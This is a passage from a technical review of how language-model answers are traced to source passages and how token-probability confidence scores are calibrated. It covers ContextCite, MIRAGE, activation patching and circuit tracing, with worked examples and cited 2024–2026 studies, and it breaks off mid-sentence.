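The case with two Kampala passages is common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the correct evidence. In a larger pooled sample, the share was 54% among questions about financial reports, because the same figure often appears in several statements. A language model did the annotation. Two human reviewers checked part of it and found that it missed some copies, so the true rates are probably higher.

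Yuan and colleagues then covered the marked location with a grey box and asked four models again. When the fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, 76–94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20–53% did. They used 25 to 32 correct answers per model and chose facts that had copies, so these are not estimates for documents in general, but the effect was large for all four models. A system that withheld every answer that stayed the same when the marked location was covered would have withheld 86% of one model's correct answers.

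ContextCite divided credit much as in the Kampala calculation. When a fact had copies, the marked block of text received about a third of the score it would have received had the fact been stated once. All the copies together received about as much as a single block normally does.

Covering every copy of the fact at once shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document. To automate this, Yuan and colleagues had a model search for other passages that stated the same fact and covered those too. This had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated copies, although across whole documents the search found only about half the pages with a copy.

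Removing passages, in any combination, cannot show which copy of the answer the model used. In the Kampala example, the four probabilities would be the same whether the model took the answer from passage [1], from passage [2] or from both.

### Saliency inside the model

Researchers with access to the model's weights can also trace an answer back to the prompt without removing passages one by one. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-step method for this, called MIRAGE.

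The first step finds the tokens in the answer that depend on the passages. For each token position $i$, software computes the model's probabilities for the next token with all the passages in the prompt and with none of them. It then measures the difference between the two distributions with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$m_i = \text{KL}\left(P^i_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}\right)$$

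The second step uses only the tokens whose $m_i$ is unusually high for that answer. For each one, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have written without the passages. It then computes how much a tiny change in each word of the passages would change the gap between the two tokens' probabilities. This sensitivity is a gradient, and methods that use gradients to score input words are called saliency methods. MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring words, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents they come from.

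In the Kampala example, the model would have written "Kampala" even without the passages. The actual and alternative tokens are the same, so the gap between them is always zero and, by the published formula, no word in the passages gets a score. MIRAGE therefore works better for answers that the passages changed than for answers they only reinforced.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements on short answers in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the human judgements 83.4% of the time with the 5% cut-off and no tuning, and 86.7% after tuning on 142 annotated examples. An entailment model working on machine translations agreed 84.2% of the time. For longer answers, they used an entailment model to score both MIRAGE's citations and the ones the language models wrote themselves. F1 was 45.6 for MIRAGE and 30.6 for self-written citations with Zephyr, but only 27.6 and 26.0 with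 LLaMA 2.

The human annotations and the entailment model both measured whether a document supported the answer. High scores therefore show that MIRAGE finds plausible citations, but not that it finds the text the language model used.

The same problem affects Qi and colleagues' example about library alarms. The model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document that describes using a code to stop an alarm already sounding. MIRAGE cited nothing, which they count as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the model may have misread the document, in which case the document did influence the answer and MIRAGE failed to detect it.

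### Testing highlights against a known source

Sun calls methods that score parts of the input "highlight explanations". The most common form gives each input token its own score. Sun points out that such scores can't capture interactions, where several tokens influence the output only in combination. The two Kampala passages are a simple case, because neither has any effect unless the other is missing. The thesis includes a framework, also published in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, for evaluating highlight explanations of how models use their context.

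A fair test of highlights needs cases where the experimenter knows which source the model used. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, try to create such cases by changing a fact, which tests the first of the two consequences that Wallat and colleagues proposed. Suppose the passages say that Makerere University opened in 1922, and the model gives that year. The experimenters change it to a false year, such as 1951, everywhere in the passages and ask again. They label the claim as coming from the passages if the model now answers 1951, and from memory if it repeats 1922.

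Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory by this test. In the four larger models, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation. The rates depend heavily on the false year. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The model may reject a passage because the year is implausible. An early version of the test left the original year in some passage titles, and correcting those titles roughly halved the rates.

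Abbas and colleagues then tested how well existing methods could separate the two groups of claims. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entailment check | 0.51 (average of six models) |
| ContextCite | 0.51 (Qwen2.5-7B only) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54–0.67, depending on the model |
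| Change at the disputed token when the passages are removed | 0.79 (average of six models) |

They attribute the entailment check's failure to post-rationalization, since a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation makes sense for ordinary prompts but not for this test, because the experimenters had removed 1922 from every passage. A good entailment model should have detected that the cited text gave a different year. Weak entailment models probably explain much of the result.

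Abbas and colleagues did not run MIRAGE, but the most successful method they tested resembles its first step. The method's AUROC was 0.76 when it was given the token to examine, but fell to 0.67 when they scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead. They conclude that it is still too inaccurate for flagging citations.

A bigger problem is that this method mainly detects what a model could have answered without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values unaided, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Following an altered passage also doesn't prove that the model used the original one. A model that answers 1951 after the passage is altered may still have taken 1922 from its weights when the original passage contained the same year.

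## How well does token-level confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

ContextCite and MIRAGE use token probabilities to measure how much a passage affected an answer. Developers more often use the same probabilities as a confidence score. The system shows the answer if the score is high, and otherwise searches again or passes the question to a person. This works only if right answers usually score higher than wrong ones.

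### From token probabilities to one score

Suppose someone asks a model when Makerere University opened, and it replies "It opened in 1922." The reply has five tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Token | It | opened | in | 1922 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Log-probability | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.92 | −0.01 |

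A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is zero for a token that is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Software adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities because the product of hundreds of probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. Here the log-probabilities add up to −0.99, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.37.

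The product penalises length. Fifty tokens at 0.98 each have a product of 0.36, although the model was nearly sure of every one. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the $T$ tokens and convert back:

$$C = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

For the Makerere reply this length-normalised score is 0.82, and the plain average of the five probabilities is 0.87. Both look comfortable, but the year is the only token that answers the question, and its probability is 0.40. In a reply of fifty tokens with the other 49 at 0.98, the normalised score would be 0.96. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, use the average log-probability as a summary, but their auditing tool also displays the score of each token, which would expose the weak year. (Whether such displays improve readers' judgement is a separate question.)

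Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position:

$$H = -\sum_{w} P(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

If the alternatives to 1922 were 1924, 1920 and 1949, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the entropy would be 1.85 bits. If one token had a probability of 0.99 and another had 0.01, the entropy would be 0.08 bits.

### A probable wording can be a false claim

All these scores describe a sequence of words, but a claim can have many wordings, and its probability is split among them. A model might reply "Kampala" with a probability of 0.50, "The capital is Kampala" with 0.30 and "It's Kampala" with 0.15. It would then name Kampala 95% of the time, but no single reply would have a probability above 0.50.

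Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. If "Entebbe" consists of the tokens "Ent" and "ebbe", the first might have a probability of 0.05 and the second 0.999, because little else can follow "Ent" here. The length-normalised score is 0.22, over four times the 0.05 probability of starting this wrong answer.

Most chat models also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This changes their token probabilities. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probability Is Not Enough* that the base model, the version before post-training, often has more accurate confidence. They tested BaseCal, a method that uses the base model to compute probabilities for the finished answer, but found only a small improvement.

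A model can also assign a probability near one to a false answer. This may happen when its training data often repeats a misconception, or when its context includes a passage that wrongly names Entebbe as the capital of Uganda.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, studied prompts where the probability of a good reply should have a known value. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", five times each, then repeated them with instructions such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every reply was a possible outcome, but the models' probabilities were far from those of real coins and dice. GPT-4.1 replied "heads" every time, with an average probability of at least 0.999. For a fair die it always replied "4", with an average probability of 0.92 instead of 0.17, although it could describe the correct distribution in follow-up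 chats. The 0.92 measures how strongly the model favours "4" as a reply, not how likely a die is to land on 4.

The DeepSeek figures are less trustworthy. DeepSeek also replied "4" ten times out of ten, but its reported average probabilities were 0.3 without the word "fair" and 0.59 with it. At those rates, ten fours in a row would happen less than once in 2,000 attempts.

### Calibration and ranking

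If a confidence score is calibrated, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

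Take ten answers in two bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

AUROC, which Abbas and colleagues used to compare attribution methods, measures ranking instead. Here it is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

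A confidence score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every confidence in the table leaves AUROC at 0.71 but raises ECE to 0.225. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.60 reduces ECE to zero, because six of the ten are right, but lowers AUROC to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Good ranking is needed by a developer who wants to send the least reliable tenth of answers to a reviewer, while a reader who sees "90% confident" beside an answer needs good calibration.

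### Sampling again, or asking the model

One alternative to token probabilities is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Comparing them word for word would count "Kampala" and "The capital is Kampala" as a disagreement. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed this with semantic entropy, which became widely known through a 2024 article in *Nature*. An entailment model groups two answers together if each implies the other, and software then computes the entropy over the groups.

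If six of ten replies about Australia's capital mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits, with each reply weighted equally. If all ten were worded differently, the entropy over wordings would be 3.32 bits, even if every reply meant Canberra.

Sampling several answers accounts for paraphrases, but it doesn't catch falsehoods the model has learned, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. It also takes more compute, because the system has to generate every extra answer and compare it with the others.

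A method that takes less compute is to have the model state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model that accepts a prompt. However, the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, and the number need not match the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

A third method, called p(True), combines the two ideas. The system asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. The wording of the original answer no longer affects the score directly, but the system needs access to token probabilities.

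### One token against ten samples

For short factual answers, the first token may contain most of the useful information. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a score based on the entropy $H$ of the 100 most probable tokens at the start of the answer, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad K = 100$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. Software skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content.

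Gabriel and Wang compared token-level confidence with agreement among ten further sampled answers. They measured agreement as the share of samples that matched the original answer in meaning, which is related to semantic entropy but simpler. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 factual questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA without any documents. A larger model judged the answers.

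| Method | Answers generated per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on the first word | 11 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence was significantly better than agreement in meaning in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang reasonably describe the two as matched. But first-token confidence needs only about one-eleventh as much generation. Adding agreement in meaning to it raised AUROC by just 0.021 on average, which suggests the two methods mostly detect the same uncertainty.

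The score shouldn't be read as a probability. If a model is split evenly between two names, the entropy is one bit. Since $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$, the formula gives a confidence of $1 - 1/6.64 \approx 0.85$ to an answer that has at most a 50% chance of being right. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Gabriel and Wang tell developers to set thresholds separately for each domain.

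The method also depends on the answer starting with the fact. In "It opened in 1922," the first token with content is "It", and its probability of 0.98 has almost nothing to do with the date. Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short answers and warn that the score won't reliably detect falsehoods that the model considers highly probable.

### What long reasoning does to the scores

Many models now write out their reasoning before the final answer. That reasoning may already contain the answer, in which case the model only has to repeat it. A high probability on the answer's tokens then shows that the answer fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

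Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using five open models and three sets of mathematical word problems. They averaged the token probabilities over either the final answer or the whole response, including the reasoning. The table gives results for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and GSMHard, a more difficult set.

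| Model and question set | Share right | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |

For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer tokens equals the share of wrong answers on both sets, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin equals the average gap. This happens when practically every answer gets a confidence of 1.00, whether it is right or wrong.

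Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE for every model on every dataset. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of Llama's token probabilities on GSM8K. The curves for right and wrong responses started together and gradually separated, so many small differences in token probability seem to distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

The whole-response score changed little with question difficulty. Llama's figures imply an average confidence of roughly 0.8 on both sets, while its accuracy fell from 82% on the easier set to 35% on the harder one. A low ECE on easy questions may mostly reflect a score that is always high, on questions the model usually gets right.

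Asking the model to check its own answer improved calibration in some cases. On GSMHard, p(True) had an ECE of 0.333 for Llama-3.1-8B, about half the ECE of confidence taken from the answer tokens. For a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the two were almost the same (0.634 for p(True) and 0.637 for the answer tokens). Ma and colleagues found that adding the self-check question to the end of the original response, instead of resending the whole exchange, gave similar calibration and cut the extra tokens to process by 88%.

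Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on GSMHard, ranging from 0.028 to 0.188 across the five models. It runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens change. This requires control over the model's internals and several extra runs. The dropout rate must also be chosen separately for each model and question set, so the results may not carry over to new questions.

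### Counting disagreements between models

Li and colleagues use a different method for long reasoning, Divergent Token Confidence (DTC), which counts the places where two models strongly disagree about the next token.

1. The main model writes a solution.
2. A smaller model from the same family reads that solution and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Software compares the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

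$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

4. It counts the positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold, and turns the count $m$ into a confidence of $0.95 - 0.09m$, with a minimum of 0.05.

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. The threshold was 0.50 for the Qwen2.5 models. A solution with three divergent tokens gets a confidence of 0.68, and one with ten or more gets 0.05. A second version raises the average token probability to the power $m + 4$, so each divergent token lowers the confidence further.

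Li and colleagues tested eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems. These are averages over all of them.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 42.4% | 0.727 |
| Length-normalised score | 39.3% | 0.738 |
| Entropy over the response | 32.7% | 0.732 |
| Stated confidence | 35.0% | 0.735 |
| DTC, count only | 13.0% | 0.753 |
| DTC with average token probability | 13.2% | 0.808 |
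| Separately trained reward model | 18.1% | 0.904 |

The improvement in ECE is large, but these figures don't apply to ordinary use, because Li and colleagues first resampled the answers so that half were right and half wrong. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B got 76.1% right before resampling, and the ECE of its average token probability was 45.3% after it. That implies an average confidence of about 95%, so with the original mix of answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 19 points. On the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition, the model got only 9.1% right, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 85 points.

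A method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.50 would have an ECE of zero on a set that is half right and half wrong. The count-only formula has its midpoint at 0.50, which probably lowers its ECE. It ranks answers only slightly better than the standard scores, so most of its advantage comes from the size of its confidence values. The second version ranks answers clearly better. The reward model ranks them better still, but it requires training to grade steps of reasoning, which other researchers had already done.

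DTC can be computed without the main model's probabilities. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Li and colleagues ran the solutions through two small Qwen2.5 models and counted the disagreements between the two. Using this count instead of DeepSeek's stated confidence reduced average ECE from 32.1–40.2%, depending on the prompt, to 13.7–16.3%. But the count was often worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, with a prompt that asked for a single confidence number, AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.671.

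Combining the two worked better. When Li and colleagues raised the stated confidence to the power $m + 4$, ECE fell from about 40% to between 3.7% and 10.5% across their four competitions, and AUROC changed by less than 0.01. These results also come from balanced sets. Asking for confidence lowered DeepSeek's average accuracy from 57.5% with an ordinary prompt to 44.9–51.5% when it had to state its confidence in the same response.

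### Correcting scores with known answers

A developer can use questions with known answers to fit a function that converts raw scores into better calibrated ones. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single fitted parameter. Isotonic regression can fit a more irregular curve, as long as a higher raw score never produces a lower corrected one.

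For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064. As few as 50 examples made a substantial difference. The harder set needed fewer examples, because a small sample of easy questions may contain hardly any of the confident mistakes needed to fit the correction.

The corrections didn't transfer reliably between datasets or models. When Ma and colleagues fitted one to Llama's GSM8K answers and applied it to GSMHard, ECE fell by 0.209. Fitting one to GSMHard and applying it to GSM8K raised ECE by 0.189. A correction fitted to Qwen3-4B's GSM8K answers raised Llama's ECE on the same questions by 0.458. A developer who changes the model therefore needs to check the correction again.

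None of these methods can correct the order when the raw score ranks a wrong answer above a right one. They change what the scores mean without adding new evidence about the answer.

### One score for each claim

A response that contains three true claims and one false claim has no single correct confidence. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, score the claims separately. GPT-4o-mini splits the response into claims of at most 15 words. The system then scores each claim $c$ by combining how often it appears in other sampled responses with a second score, $\text{ver}(c)$:

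$$\text{conf}(c) = \alpha\,\text{freq}(c) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}(c)$$

For open models, $\text{ver}(c)$ is the length-normalised probability of the claim. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, it is the confidence the model states. The weight $\alpha$ can differ between models. The last step is a correction such as temperature scaling.

On TriviaQA with GPT-4o, the claim scores were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.006 compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling on whole responses. They were worse at picking out mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.623 compared with 0.765 for whole responses. The chosen $\alpha$ was 1, so the claim scores came entirely from agreement across samples.

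In Abbasli and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, ECE was higher with their method than with an uncorrected baseline for Llama-3.1-8B (0.200 versus 0.046) and Mistral-7B (0.123 versus 0.044), although they write that it was lower for every model. The usefulness of knowing which sentence to check is a stronger reason to score claims separately than these figures are.

The method did badly on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) with GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. GPT-4o stated false claims confidently, and the method's scores reflected that confidence. LMvsLM, which uses follow-up questions to find contradictions, had an ECE of 0.112 with GPT-4o but 0.997 with Mistral-7B, so questioning the model further doesn't reliably fix the problem either.

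DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning contains many intermediate claims, and averaging in their scores obscures the score of the final answer. Abbasli and colleagues recommend extracting claims only from the final answer.

### Which models return token probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. Commercial providers return less, and much of the public information about current models comes from users' posts on developer forums. The table summarises what those users report.

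| Model | Token probabilities returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Top 20 tokens |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Yes, but not with a fixed data format |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Top 20 tokens |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning off | Request failed |
| OpenAI models, reasoning on | None |
| Gemini 2.5 | Conflicting reports |
| Gemini 3.x | None |

The GPT-4.1 nano report comes from a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, and the GPT-5.4 reports come from *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI has withheld token probabilities for its reasoning models since o1-preview, and that gpt-5-chat, which doesn't reason, didn't return them either. Turning reasoning off therefore doesn't guarantee access to the probabilities.

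Google's policy seems clearer for its newer models. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug, a reply said that Google intentionally no longer returns them for 3.X models. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* could get them from preview versions until requests suddenly began to fail. One of them wrote that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too, but J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

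Toney-Wails and Wails could get the top 20 tokens from DeepSeek in 2025. A software library documented on pkg.go.dev still lists log-probabilities as an option in DeepSeek's chat interface, though it may not work with every model or mode.

Gabriel and Wang define first-token confidence using 100 tokens, so even 20 are too few to compute it. With Gemini 3.x, or an OpenAI model with reasoning enabled, a developer can still sample several answers, ask for a stated confidence, or run the response through two open models and count their disagreements.

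## What can be read from the computation inside the model?

A researcher with an open-weight model can examine the activations from which the model computes its token probabilities, as well as the probabilities themselves. The table lists the main methods, from those that give the weakest evidence about what caused an output to those that give the strongest.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can show |
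|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Reads how heavily each position draws on earlier ones | Where information may have come from |
| Probes | Trains a small classifier on activations | That some information is present |
| Gradients | Computes how the output would respond to a tiny change | What the output is sensitive to, close to this prompt |
| Interventions | Changes an activation and runs the rest of the model again | That the activation affects the output |

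### Attention weights

Each Transformer layer runs several attention heads side by side. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for its own position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. Its output is a weighted sum of vectors, called values, that it computes from those positions:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

When attention weights are plotted as lines from the answer back to the passage, the thickest line doesn't necessarily lead to the answer's source. Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Kampala" in the passage. If the value vector there is close to zero, the head takes almost nothing from it. After the first layer, the vector at "Kampala" also contains information from earlier words, so a high weight on that position needn't mean that the word itself mattered. Llama-3.1-8B also has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a plot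 of one head leaves out 1,023 others.

### Probes

To find out whether a model registers that a document is relevant, researchers could run it on many prompts, some with relevant documents and some without, and record the activation $h$ at one layer and position each time. They would then fit a classifier such as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. If this probe classifies new prompts correctly, the activation contains information about relevance.

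The model may still make no use of that information. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the document names the country in the question and 0 if it doesn't. The second, $h_2$, is 1 if the document is in French. Later layers compute the logit of a citation as

$$u = 3h_1 + 0\,h_2$$

A probe can read the document's language from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy, but changing $h_2$ doesn't affect whether the model cites. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so they can hold a lot of information that plays no part in a given output.

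A powerful probe can also learn to solve the task itself from the words encoded in the activation. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does well on those too, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't read.

### Gradients

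MIRAGE computes gradients for words in the prompt, and researchers can do the same for numbers inside the model. Multiplying the gradient by the number itself gives an estimate of that number's contribution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, score single neurons this way:

$$\text{score} = m \cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial m}$$

where $m$ is the neuron's activation and $u$ is the sum of the highest output logits. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1, so turning it off should lower $u$ by about 1.

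The estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly. When two passages both name Kampala, it can therefore give both low scores, as leave-one-out can. MIRAGE's saliency scores have the same weakness.

### Activation patching

Researchers can intervene by changing a value inside the model and observing the result, rather than guessing what the change would do. In activation patching, the new value comes from another run of the same model, so it is at least one that the model produces by itself.

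Van Dort and Heuss used it to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to cite. They ran each of their PopQA questions twice. In the clean run, the document contained the answer. In the corrupted run, the document was a sentence with the same structure about something else, as if "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" became "Lima is the capital of Peru". The replacement names had the same number of tokens as the originals, so the two prompts lined up token by token.

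1. The model processes both prompts, and software saves the activations.
2. The model processes one of the prompts again. At one layer and position, software replaces the activation with the saved one from the other run.
3. The experimenters measure the model's tendency to cite, using the logit difference between the opening bracket and the full stop.

They put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

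Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If copying one clean activation into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so that activation restored half of the lost preference for citing. This method shows which activations can restore a citation. To find which ones the citation depends on, researchers copy corrupted activations into the clean run instead.

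For the patching, Van Dort and Heuss kept only prompts that followed one template and for which the two runs clearly favored opposite tokens. This makes the averages less noisy, but the results describe only clear-cut cases.

### How Llama decides to cite

The first important step happens at the word "Uganda" in the document, where the MLP in the earliest layer adds information to the vector. Attention then carries information from there to the word "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the activation at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Since the question is identical in both runs, the vector there must carry some information about the document. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this information as a flag that the name has appeared before.

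Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a series of conditions that must all hold. In later layers, a few components raise the opening bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. Because the measure is the difference between these two logits, it can't distinguish a component that promotes citing from one that stops the sentence from ending.

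They conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow match between names, and their paired runs support part of this. The corrupted document changes both the country and the city, so the runs never include a document that names the right country without answering the question, such as "Kampala is the largest city in Uganda". If the model cited that sentence as readily as the original, the case for shallow matching would be much stronger.

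### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying them by 1.2 restored over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with a negligible effect on its answers. Multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, with a slight loss of accuracy. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but both results show that these components affect whether the model cites a source.

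Across the whole PopQA set, amplifying the components produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones. A mild setting of 1.1 worked best overall. The components seem to control how readily the model cites in general, so a developer who amplifies them to fix missing citations should expect some unwanted ones.

The effect carried over only weakly to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. A reply's citations counted as strictly correct only if they included every necessary document and no others. Amplification raised the share of replies with strictly correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4% on 6,808 questions. With slightly stronger amplification, the number of replies with both a correct answer and strictly correct citations rose from 4 to 124. The scoring missed citations worded like "from Document 1", so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

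These interventions change how likely the model is to write "[1]", regardless of what it did with the document, so none of them makes a citation more faithful.

### Does citing run apart from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss reasoned that if citations were faithful, the activation at the answer token should be central to the decision to cite. It contributed, but it wasn't among the most influential activations. They inferred that a separate process may produce the citation in parallel with the answer.

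Some evidence suggests that a model's citations can change with little or no change to its answers. In experiments on PopQA, researchers could make missing citations appear with little effect on the answers. In Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, adding four words changed which passage Qwen cited for Heath Ledger but not the answer.

Patching may understate the role of the answer token because it detects only what differs between two runs. If the model writes "Kampala" in both, much of the activation at that word will be the same, and copying that shared part from one run to the other can't reveal how much the citation depends on it. Van Dort and Heuss also describe a correct answer token as necessary for the citation, which fits poorly with the idea of two separate processes.

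The HotpotQA results suggest some overlap too. Amplifying the citation components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which shouldn't happen if those components affected only citing. A change in the length or style of the replies could also explain the increase, since replies were scored by whether they contained the right answer string. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they studied one model with 8 billion parameters, and that they couldn't compare the two sets of components because they didn't trace how the model produces its answers.

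The experiments make it plausible that Llama can cite a document it didn't use, because its choice of citation depends heavily on a matching name. They don't show how often this happens, or whether any particular citation is unfaithful.

### From components to features

Patching shows which components affect the answer but not what they compute. An attention head, an MLP or even a single neuron can have many unrelated functions. One neuron might respond to a city, a verb ending and a type of punctuation, so finding that it affects the answer doesn't explain why.

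*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a method for translating a model's computation into simpler units and producing an attribution graph for one output token.

**The replacement model.** They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLPs. Its units are called features. With $x^\ell$ as the original model's activation at layer $\ell$, the features at that layer are

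$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\right)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features at that layer and all earlier ones together reconstruct the MLP's output:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction. It also penalises having many features active at once, which makes the features sparse. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token. Sparse features are often easier to understand than neurons. For example, a feature might respond only to Texas.

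The replacement model only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the two models, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes force the outputs to match exactly, but the two models could still reach the same output in different ways.

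**The edges.** In the corrected model, the direct effect of one feature on another is its activation times an effective weight:

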